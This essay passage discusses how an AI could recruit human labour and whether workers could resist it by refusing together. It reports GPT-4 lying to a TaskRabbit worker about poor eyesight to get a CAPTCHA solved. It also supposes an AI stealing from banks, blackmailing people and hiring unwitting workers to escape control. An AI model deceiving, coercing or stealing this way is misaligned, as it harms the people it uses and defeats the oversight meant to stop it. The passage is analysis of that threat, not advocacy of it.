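An AI could get people to do physical work by paying them. In a safety test that OpenAI described in 2023, an early version of GPT-4 got a worker on the odd-jobs website TaskRabbit to solve a picture puzzle of the kind websites use to block programs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it answered that it had poor eyesight. Researchers were helping it, so the test doesn't show that it could have hired someone unaided. In 2025 Anthropic let a Claude model run a small shop in its San Francisco office. The model could email a partner company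 for physical help, and the company's staff restocked the shelves. The shop lost money, and everyone involved knew about the experiment, but it needed no robot. *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* suggests that an AI could fund such work by stealing from banks or cryptocurrency exchanges.

People who take these jobs may not know what their work is for. Someone who replaces a cooling fan in a data centre usually can't tell whose program is running there, and has no reason to ask if the order comes from an ordinary company account. An AI could also mislead people or threaten to publish their secrets. It could do all this without wanting anything in the sense Searle had in mind.

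Workers can use their importance as leverage only if enough of them refuse together. If a system needs 1,000 people to keep it running and 50,000 can do the work, at least 49,001 would have to refuse to stop it, and the operator, whether a company or an AI, could offer more money to anyone who wavered. If only 1,100 people have the years of training the job requires, 101 refusals are enough. The Taiwanese technicians whose knowledge nobody has written down are in this stronger position.

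AI could weaken that position well before robots replace anyone. In Davidson and Hadshar's first stage, an AI watches through a worker's camera and tells the worker what to do, so people without training can do jobs that used to take years to learn. This would take as many workers as before, but they could come from almost anywhere. Lee thinks an AI could run a whole society this way a decade or more before robots could do everything people do, if people were willing to obey it, which he hopes they wouldn't be.

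Even workers who act together may lose if their opponent can hurt them more than they can hurt it. In September 1944, about 30,000 Dutch railway workers struck against the German occupation at the request of their government in exile. The occupiers used German crews to keep military trains running and, in retaliation, blocked food shipments to the cities in the west for weeks. This contributed to a famine that killed around 20,000 people that winter. The railway workers stayed out until the liberation. If people went on strike against machines that also ran their ports and power stations, they might face shortages long before the machines ran out of parts.
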